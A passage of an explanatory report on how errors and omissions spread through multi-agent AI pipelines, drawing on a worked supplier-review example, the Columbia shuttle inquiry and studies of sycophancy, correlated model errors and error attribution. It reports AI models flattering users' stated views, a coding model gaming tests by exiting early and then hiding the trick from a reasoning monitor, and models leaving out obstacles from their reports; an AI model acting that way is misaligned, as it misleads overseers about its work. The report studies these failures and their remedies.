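| Lack of control | 200 units for every idea passed on | 4.40 | −2.0 |

The small increase in the first condition was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not confirm Sah and Stiglitz's prediction, although an earlier pilot with engineering and science students did. In the main experiment, adding a second superior had a large effect only when students had to pay for every idea they passed on.

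Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control discourages reporting far more than fear of criticism does. But their experiment represented lack of control as an administrative fee, for the time an employee would spend answering a superior's questions, and fear of criticism as a fine. Students could avoid the fine by checking their ideas and passing on only the good ones, while the fee applied even to ideas they knew were good. The difference between the conditions may therefore reflect how the charges worked as much as the psychology. A safer conclusion is that people report less when they face a charge for every report, especially if another layer of hierarchy makes the report less likely to succeed.

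The study also concerned promising ideas, where staying silent means losing a chance to improve the business, rather than bad news, where it may let a serious mistake go ahead.

### Engineers' doubts about the shuttle Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how such pressures can combine. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

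In its main report, published in August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how engineers asked for military images of the wing during the flight, partly through their own department instead of the mission's formal chain of command. The chair of the Mission Management Team tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the images, found nobody, and stopped the effort to get them. The board observed that the engineers then had to prove there was a danger before managers would get the images they needed to prove it.

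Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, drafted an email that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other members of the assessment team said people who raised contrary views risked ridicule from colleagues and managers. Their fear resembles evaluation apprehension. Rocha, however, had already asked for images and had reason to think that asking again would achieve little.

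The format of the report also hid some of the doubt. One of the team's slides had a reassuring title about earlier impact tests. Near the bottom, it gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. A busy manager could easily have missed that the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests. The board commented that as information moves up a hierarchy, "key explanations and supporting information is filtered out".

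Yet some of the uncertainty did reach the Mission Management Team. The manager who presented the findings mentioned that the size of the foam and the place it had hit were uncertain. He also reported that the analysis did not predict a burn-through, and the chair summed this up as no danger to the flight. Better upward reporting might not have been enough, because the engineers' own analysis was mostly reassuring. Images of the wing could have shown whether that analysis was wrong.

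### Whether agents have reasons to filter

The agents in the Norvale pipeline have limited space, so the capacity explanation applies to them directly. They have no salaries, promotions or friendships to protect, so the explanations based on motive apply only if something else gives them a similar reason to filter what they report.

Training can lead a model to filter what it reports. Developers often have people or programs score a model's outputs, then adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If welcome news scores higher, the model can learn to produce it without any concern for the scorers' feelings. In the second experiment by Manis and colleagues, listeners gave more favourable ratings to people who relayed information the listeners liked, which suggests why human scorers might favour welcome news.

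*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) examined data used to train language models and found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. The researchers also asked five AI assistants to comment on a piece of writing, and sometimes added that the user liked or disliked it. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user had claimed to like it. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows that a stated preference can change an assessment even when the evidence stays the same.

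Automatic scoring can create a similar incentive. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming model that learned during training to make tests pass without doing the work. Sometimes it ended the program early, so the tests never ran but the scoring system counted them as passed. When the researchers penalized the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it learned to use them without mentioning them. Employees can learn to hide problems in the same way when admitting them leads to trouble, although the model did not need to fear trouble to learn this behavior.

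Nobody had told the Norvale summarizer, however, whether the purchasing department hoped to keep or drop the supplier, so it could not slant the summary toward a particular manager's opinion. It could have learned a general preference for clean, confident statements, but limited space or poor judgment about what mattered is a simpler explanation for the missing warning. An analyst whose instructions mentioned that the department was looking for suppliers to cut would have more opportunity to tell the department what it wanted to hear.

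Reporting can also have a downside for an agent, as it did for the students who had to pay for each idea. A message may have a strict word limit, so that mentioning a problem leaves less room for the result. Or the software around the agent may reject any report of an unfinished task and make the agent try again. Over many training runs, either could favour agents that leave problems out.

A pipeline could repeat such a bias more consistently than an office. Employees differ, so one outspoken manager may restore a doubt that others had softened. If every stage runs on the same model, all of them are likely to skew their reports in the same direction, as in the calculation where each level passed on slightly more good news than bad.

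Direct tests of rank among agents seem to be rare. Xie and colleagues found that a false notice spread much further from a hub than from a worker, but the hub also had more connections, so the result doesn't show that agents defer to a superior. A better experiment would give a summarizer the same mixed evidence and vary only the length limit and the description of the reader. The reader could be a superior or an equal, and could favour one decision or express no opinion. If the doubts reappeared under a longer limit, lack of space would be the likely cause. If they disappeared mainly when a reader wouldn't welcome them, even with plenty of space, the agents would be filtering much as people do.

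### Agents that leave out failures

The evidence is clearer that agents sometimes fail to report problems. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. If an agent in a pipeline passed on one of those answers, the next agent would have no sign that the chart had been missing.

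The problem did not disappear with newer models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Evidently, a model can act better without getting better at reporting what it couldn't do.

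OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models could often recognise an obstacle and had room to mention it, so limited capacity probably doesn't fully explain the omissions. The finding doesn't establish that the models were trying to please anyone. They may have treated the obstacle as an unimportant detail until the instructions made its importance clear, much as a new employee might not realise that a manager wants to hear about failed attempts.

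These tests measured what a model reported about its own work, but the summarizer in the Norvale case had to pass on another agent's doubt. An agent might do one well and the other badly, so a builder would need to test both.

### Which remedies carry over

The remedies that assume nothing about motives are the easiest to transfer to agents. Downs pointed out that duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle of a hierarchy look inefficient but let senior officials check how much the official channels distort information. Re-grounding provides the same check in a pipeline. It helps whether an upstream agent left something out for lack of space, because of its training, or by chance.

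Access to the original evidence works best when nobody has to request it. The Columbia board recommended that NASA make imaging every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement, so that engineers would no longer have to justify a special request. Similarly, the builder of an agent pipeline can send the source to a later stage by default. Duplicate channels work less well for agents than for people, because copies of one summarizer may leave out the same things.

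A separate reporting channel is also useful for agents, though for a somewhat different reason. The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority that would be funded by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Its engineers would be freer to object because the managers they criticised would not control their budget. An agent has no budget to protect, but a separate channel can deliver its warnings without passing them through later summaries, which might drop them. The retrieval agent's doubt could go straight to the purchasing manager, while the profit figures continued through the other stages.

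Developers can also separate the two kinds of report during training. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write a second report after its ordinary answer, describing whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this report only for honesty, and an admission could not lower the score of the original answer. In tests that provoked GPT-5 Thinking to misbehave, it broke the rules without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. But a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't recognised, so this method would not have helped with the Norvale analyst, which never saw the year of the accounts.

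Rewarding bad news requires more adaptation for agents. A manager who thanks an employee for a warning may encourage the next one, but thanking an agent in a pipeline doesn't change the underlying model, so the reward has to come during training. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that appears complete, 0.3 to an honest report of an obstacle, and 0 to a false report that it detects. If it detects a fraction *d* of false reports, hiding an obstacle scores 1 − *d* on average, so honesty scores higher only if the grader detects more than 70% of false reports. Raising the score for an honest report to 0.8 lowers that threshold to 20%.

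OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-5. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, sometimes with broken tools, and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them. A company that buys access to a finished model usually can't repeat such training, but it can instruct the model to report failed steps and unresolved doubts, and test whether the model does so. It can also make its own software accept "I could not find the latest accounts" as a valid result.

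Other remedies depend on human motives. Anonymous reporting protects employees from retaliation, and job security makes it safer for them to contradict a superior. O'Reilly and Roberts found that trust between colleagues matters too. An agent faces no retaliation and has no job to lose. Telling it that honesty is safe might still change what it writes, because models respond to the wording of their instructions. But a builder would have to measure that effect rather than infer it from research on people.

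## Why errors become harder to detect at each stage

An agent can report only the mistakes it has recognised, so the rest are left for a later checker. An error's *detectability* is the chance that a given checker notices it in the form it has at a given stage. This depends on the checker as well as the error. A person with Norvale's accounts open can spot a wrong year at once, but a reviewer that receives only the finished report has nothing to compare the year with.

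### From a figure to an explanation

The retrieval agent reported that Norvale made an operating profit of €4.2 million in 2022. Anyone with access to the register could check this by opening one document. The analyst used the figure to calculate a 30% fall. To check that, someone has to find two profit figures, confirm their years, and repeat the calculation. They can't work out the figures used from the percentage alone, since a fall from €10 million to €7 million is also 30%.

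The writer then stated that profitability was deteriorating because of higher energy costs. "Deteriorating" fits a fall of any size, and accounts rarely state how much of a change in profit is due to energy costs, so a checker would have to investigate the business itself. At each step, the check takes more work and fewer findings would prove the statement wrong.

A calculation can also expose an error. If an agent misread Norvale's revenue as €3.0 million, the number might look plausible for a small foundry, but the analyst would compute an operating margin of 140%, which should make almost any reader suspicious.

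A reviewer without the sources can only check whether the messages agree with each other. The Norvale messages do, because the writer repeats the analyst's 30% exactly. A consistency check catches an error when other stages contradict it, so it misses an error that every later stage has relied on.

### What happened to 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar tried to measure how much harder errors become to detect at each stage of their four-agent financial pipeline. They used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions and answers about company filings. Right after the first stage, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

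Two checkers then examined the output of every stage. One was gpt-4o, a larger OpenAI model, which had to flag suspicious claims without seeing the right answers. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with reference values, including those in the researcher agent's text from before the changes.

| Output checked | Found by gpt-4o | Found by number matcher | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
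| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of gpt-4o's decline came at the analyst's step, where figures became ratios and growth rates. The reviewer's step made little difference, probably because the reviewer edits the text without turning it into anything new. Both checkers missed 82 errors (23.7%) in the final output, but most errors (244, or 70.5%) remained detectable by at least one checker at every stage.

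A stronger judge finds more errors, at least at the start. Given the researcher's output, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five models tested, found 87.0%. Without reference values, a model has to judge whether a number is plausible. The four models with separate results for each type of number caught 71% to 98% of the changed percentages but only 49% to 86% of the changed dollar amounts, because a large company's costs would still be plausible if they were 20% higher. The paper does not give the judges' false-alarm rates, which matter because a judge could catch every error by flagging every number.

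### Hidden errors and missing errors

A checker may miss an error because it is well hidden or because the text no longer contains it. The detection rates in the table are percentages of all 346 errors, including any that were no longer in a stage's output. In a separate experiment without any checks, Singh and Pawar counted how many of the wrong numbers remained at each stage. The researcher's output contained 96.8% of them, the analyst's 92.2%, the writer's 65.9%, and the final report 60.7%. The writer may have left out many numbers because of its length limit.

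That experiment used gemini-2.5-flash instead of gpt-4o-mini, so the two sets of results can't be combined exactly. But if both pipelines dropped errors at the same rate, the share of remaining errors that gpt-4o found would have risen from about 74% at the first stage to 84% at the last.

This calculation counted only errors that still appeared as the original wrong number, so an error that survived only as a wrong growth rate or a mistaken explanation would count as gone. Those errors should be the hardest to detect. The experiment shows that a late check finds fewer of the original errors, but not how much of the decline comes from concealment. To find that out, researchers would have to record whether each error had disappeared, remained as a number, or survived only in its consequences.

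### Early gates and a late check

The separate experiment also compared running the pipeline with no checks, with a check after the last agent, and with a gate after each of the first three agents. The final check and the gates all used the same number-matching program.

| | No check | Check at the end | Three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
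| Reports free of planted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Consistency score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies its work at all. The gates clearly worked, but the comparison does not isolate timing. The gates came earlier than the end check, but there were also three of them, and they sent corrections to the next agent. The end check could not pass on corrections, so it could not reduce the number of errors in the report, and its 2.3-point lead over no check is probably ordinary variation between runs.

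A fairer test would include an end check that returns a faulty report for rewriting. That check might do quite well, since about 60% of the wrong numbers were still recognisable in the final reports. Early correction would probably keep some advantage, because if a checker corrects Boeing's costs only at the end, someone must also recalculate the growth rate and reconsider the explanation.

The gates also had reference values for the numbers they checked, which deployed pipelines often lack. A gate can look up a figure that an agent copied from a known filing, but it has no list of correct answers for why a supplier's profits fell. Many pipelines would realistically have to use a model judge like gpt-4o instead, which found 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and raised an unknown number of false alarms.

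The consistency scores show that a reviewer without sources can mislead. The model that assigned them could not see the right answers, and it scored reports with gates lowest, mainly because a gate sometimes removed a wrong number without the right one replacing it. A builder who relied on these scores would have kept the end check and rejected the gates.

### Why three gates did little more than one

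The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors respectively. Singh and Pawar take this as evidence that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative, and advise builders to invest in the first gate. These percentages are also shares of all 346 errors, though many of those errors had disappeared before the later gates ran.

| Gate after | Errors still present | Caught, of all errors | Caught, of errors still present |
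|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

When judged only on the errors that could still reach it, the gate after the analyst worked nearly as well as the previous one. The gate after the writer was less effective, but the 10.7% figure makes it look much worse than it was.

If the three gates had missed errors independently, about 11% of errors (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) would have slipped past all of them, and the gates would have caught the other 89%. They actually caught 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first gate alone, because the later gates mostly caught errors that the first had already caught. At least 158 of the errors that the first gate caught were still in the analyst's output, so the analyst had often repeated a wrong number despite the attached correction. The later gates were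 useful mainly for repeating those corrections.

This is unsurprising, because all three gates ran the same program with the same kind of reference values. If the program failed to match "$71.2B" with 71,200 million at one gate, it would probably fail at the next. Repeating a check gives little protection against errors it can't recognise.

### A chain in which errors shrank

Another experiment seems to contradict the idea that errors snowball. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, without planting any errors. They split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score combines how closely the claims resemble verified facts with a language model's judgement of whether they are supported, so it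 isn't the share of false claims.

In the three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last (lower is better). But factual accuracy, the agreement with reference facts, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The claim-by-claim results help explain how both could happen. From one agent to the next, agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, made 19.4% less doubtful, and made 7.3% worse. Another 3.8% had been right before an agent distorted or removed them, and 11.4% disappeared, so later agents improved the score partly by writing less.

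The choice of models also affected the score. GPT-5.3 was always the first agent in the main runs and Llama 3 70B always the third, so the falling score could reflect a difference between models. The researchers separately tried all six orders of the three models. Chains that ended with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 as the first agent, so its score was lower, and therefore better, at the end of a chain, with about the same accuracy. This suggests that some of the improvement is real. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of up to seven agents, but report no results for them.

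The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Many wrong numbers disappeared in Singh and Pawar's unchecked pipeline too. Errors shrink when later agents have another way to reach the truth. Every agent in the general-knowledge chains received the original question and all earlier answers, and could compare a doubtful claim with what it had learned in training. The analyst and writer in the financial pipeline had only the previous agent's text. Their training was also less likely to help, because a model knows a lot about photosynthesis but is unlikely to remember a particular company's costs, and it can't remember Norvale's 2025 profit if nobody published it before the training ended.

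### How much a second opinion adds

The three gates failed together because they were copies of one program, but different language models can also fail together. *Correlated errors* are errors that agents or checkers tend to make on the same items, so a second opinion adds little.

Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The correlation *r* measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both checkers always miss the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss is

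0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

or 12%, three times as high. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, and the second checker is worthless.

For a larger group there is a convenient summary. Averaging *n* independent opinions of equal quality divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by *n*. If every pair of opinions has correlation *r*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent opinions. The group is then worth only

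*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to Clemen and Winkler, who studied how to combine dependent sources of information. Five checkers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Correlation *r* | 3 checkers | 5 checkers | 10 checkers | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
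| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | at most 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | at most 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | at most 2 |

The last column is 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred checkers provide no more information than two independent ones. The effective number measures how much information a group provides, but it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right, because that also depends on how accurate the checkers are and which errors they share.

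### Different models, same mistakes

Builders often use models from different companies in the hope of avoiding shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from more than 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On the public leaderboard HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, whose questions had up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

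Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even across different companies and architectures. When one model graded another, these shared mistakes raised the grade, because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict even if they aren't alike, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating for each question how often other models agree on a wrong answer. But a second opinion fails to catch the error whether the two models agree because they are alike or because the question misleads them both.

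*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Other researchers have calculated the effective number of opinions in panels of models that judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used combinations of models and prompts to validate labels for online shopping. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers.

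| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 6 leading and 5 small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Even when Kohli's nine judges all agreed, as they did on 319 of 1,000 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they all agreed on. Some of these errors are debatable, because the right answer was defined as the one most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed. But on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

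The evidence is mixed on whether using different model families reduces the correlation. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt did. In Kohli's panel, the difference was small (about 0.44 versus 0.39), and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

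Differences in capability may matter more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones, which is why their mixed panel has the highest effective number in the table. Yet on the same 400 test items, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. A weak checker can add independence and still make the vote less accurate, so a builder would need to test panels on cases with known answers before choosing one.

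A panel with a low effective number can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But on the four sets of questions, Kohli's panel did either no better than its best judge or clearly worse.

### A reviewer that shares the author's model

Pipelines often use one model for every stage, so the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science. One model solved a problem and another judged whether the solution was right. The researchers calculated how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer.

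A judge is much less useful if it tends to accept the solver's mistakes. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers. If the judge also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or 69%, of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right.

Models gained least when they judged their own answers and most when a model from another family judged them. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason self-checking added so little for newer models, which is that they already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 did this in 96% of its answers and the DeepSeek models in 73%, so a further check by the same model may have had few errors left to find.

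*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 documents and pieces of code that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Opus 4.6 as a reviewer.

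The experiment's data also had problems. An audit found that the same-model reviews had no raw output on file, and Song excluded one run because its findings appeared in the script that had written the files. The errors were planted rather than made by the author's model, and shared blind spots might matter more for a model's own mistakes.

### One source that looks like several

Checkers that use quite different models can still fail together if they rely on the same source. *False corroboration* occurs when several reports seem to confirm a claim but one of them is the source of all the others.

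*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how easily repeated copies of a report mislead language models. The study used false claims about invented people, so no model could know the truth. Each model saw either one news report of a claim or three identical copies from different invented outlets, and had to answer whether the claim was true. Seeing three copies instead of one raised the share of false claims accepted from 21% to 90% for phi4, a small Microsoft model, and from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of false claims after a single report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they were responding to how the reports were presented.

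A note explaining that all three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to the two small models. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to confirm every claim. But when the three reports were worded differently, Gemini accepted all the false claims if it had no note, and 36% of them if a note said the reports were rewrites. This matters for pipelines because agents usually rewrite what they receive. Rewriting also makes copies hard to detect automatically. A program that compares wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten.

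Shao and colleagues found that an obvious remedy, telling the receiving agent to count each source only once, can help or harm. In their test, each of two sources issued three reports about a yes-or-no question, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. For someone who starts with no opinion, three matching reports justify 86% confidence if they are independent, 74% if they share some of their errors (a correlation of 0.3), and only 65% if they are exact copies.

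When the reports from each source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers got worse because they ignored useful evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies. The handoff therefore needs to state how the reports are related as well as where they came from.

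Errors become harder to detect when agents store their conclusions for later use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an early error stored as an assumption can later look like corroborating evidence. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) describes the same problem in memory that several agents share, where entries from one source can form a false majority and the resulting conclusion is then stored as new evidence. Checking that a new entry agrees with the old ones can miss these errors. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that tests of agreement, consistency and source authority each let some falsehoods through.

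The Norvale recommendation could start such a loop. Suppose the purchasing department keeps the supplier but archives the report, and next year's analyst reads in it that profitability is deteriorating. If the retrieval agent opens the 2022 accounts again, the old report will seem to confirm the new one, although both rest on the same accounts. To be useful, a second check would have to go back to the register and search it differently from the retrieval agent, for example by sorting Norvale's filings by date.

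## Tracing a wrong decision back to the stage that caused it

Suppose the purchasing manager ends Norvale's contract, reads the 2025 accounts a month later, and asks the pipeline's builders what went wrong. The builders have a log of every message, and every stage did something they might want to fix. The retrieval agent opened old accounts, the summarizer left out the year, the analyst compared the wrong years, the writer invented a cause, and the final agent was too confident. Only some of these faults led to the decision.

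### The cause, the first symptom and the last chance

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a formal test for telling them apart. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the run continue from there. Let *τ* be the original run and *τ*′ the corrected one, and let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. The mistake was decisive if

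*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

Zhang and colleagues define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. This definition is *counterfactual* because it depends on the outcome of a run that never happened.

The decisive error was the retrieval agent's choice of filing. If it had opened the 2025 accounts, the summarizer would still have dropped the year, but the analyst would have compared €6.6 million with €6.0 million and reported a 10% rise. The final agent would then have had no reason to end the contract. Deleting the writer's remark about energy costs would have left the 30% fall in the report and probably wouldn't have changed the advice.

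The first visible symptom came two stages later, when the analyst wrongly claimed that profit had fallen since the last review. The retrieval agent and the summarizer had written only true statements, so someone who searched the log for the first false one would blame the analyst, even though its arithmetic was right.

In this run, nothing looked wrong until after the summarizer had finished, but the summarizer was the last stage that could have caught the error. No later agent received the year or the warning, and none could open the register.

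Whether the summarizer's omission was also decisive depends on what counts as success. If the summary had included the year, the analyst would not have reported a fall, so the manager would probably have kept the contract. But the analyst still couldn't have assessed the current accounts unless the pipeline allowed it to send the retrieval agent back for them.

The best place for a repair is sometimes a different stage from the one where the decisive error occurred. Similarly, Bu and colleagues gained more by re-grounding after a handoff that lost information than before it. A required field for the financial year would guard against any outdated filing, whatever led the retrieval agent to open it.

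### When two errors are each enough

Now suppose a clerk also left a zero off the bank debt limit in the final agent's instructions, so the agent drops any supplier that owes more than €5 million instead of €50 million. Norvale still owes about €9.5 million. Opening the right accounts would no longer save the contract, because the debt would still exceed the mistaken limit. Correcting only the limit wouldn't save it either, because the analyst would still report a 30% fall in profit. Both errors are serious, but neither passes the test for a decisive error. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

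The published definitions treat this case differently. Zhang and colleagues suppose that after the correction, the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would repair the debt limit too, so the retrieval error would become decisive again. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects one step and then reruns the steps after it. The wrong limit would remain, so no single correction would succeed.

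Builders will find it more useful to identify the smallest set of corrections that would have made the run succeed. With the wrong debt limit, both mistakes must be corrected. In the original case, if success only means keeping the contract, correcting either the retrieval or the summary is enough. Splitting the blame equally would hide this difference, since each mistake would get half in both cases.

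An agent may act differently each time it runs, so a single successful rerun after a correction might be luck. Suppose many reruns from the same point succeed 30% of the time without the correction and 90% with it. The correction then raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, but a single rerun of each version would give a poor estimate of that difference. Rerunning every suspicious step many times takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually have people or models read the logs or compare each step with a reference answer.

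### How well models find the responsible step

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each a small team of GPT-4o agents for one question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs and recording which agent was responsible for each failure, at which step, and why. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion.

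The experts' guidelines differed from the formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts first chose the agent with the most serious mistake and then chose a step. They also had to name an agent when none had made an obvious mistake. The paper describes no reruns to confirm that correcting the chosen step would have made the task succeed.

GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until it found an error, and repeatedly choosing the half more likely to contain the error. The table gives simple averages over the two types of system, with and without GPT-4o having the right answer to the original question.

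| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Even the best method for finding the step that caused the error did little better than guessing. Magentic-One's logs had up to 130 steps, and accuracy fell almost to zero on the longest ones. When any answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct, the whole-log method's accuracy on that system rose to 43.1%, which would at least help a person decide where to start reading.

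The models did better at identifying which agent was most often responsible for failures. With all three methods, they picked Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, as the experts had. A builder with dozens of failed runs might therefore learn which agent needs work even if many of the individual diagnoses are wrong.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists several later methods that have improved on these results. One of them, *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), has a model work through the counterfactual test in writing. The model infers a cause, proposes a small correction, and predicts whether the run would then have succeeded. The method found the right step in 47.5% of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 29.3% of those by Magentic-One.

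*AgentTrace* (2026) reports a score of 94.9% on its own collection of 550 runs, using a graph of how the steps affected one another. That score isn't comparable with the others because the runs are different. The paper also classifies 173 mistakes that an ordinary language model made when asked to find the earliest cause. In 47.4% of them, the model chose the step where the error became visible, which in the Norvale case would mean blaming the analyst.

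### Wrong answers that look right

Liu and colleagues built AgentHallu from runs that ended in a plausible answer, like the Norvale recommendation. They left out runs in which the agent crashed or gave up, which are easy to recognise as failures. They collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, 443 of them with wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding the responsible step, with 41.1% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it saw the steps one at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens.

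Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. On average, the five leading commercial models found the right step in only 11.6% of those cases. Among retrieval errors, every model had the most trouble with badly aimed search queries, where the agent looks for the wrong thing and then accurately reports what it finds. The Norvale retrieval error was similar.

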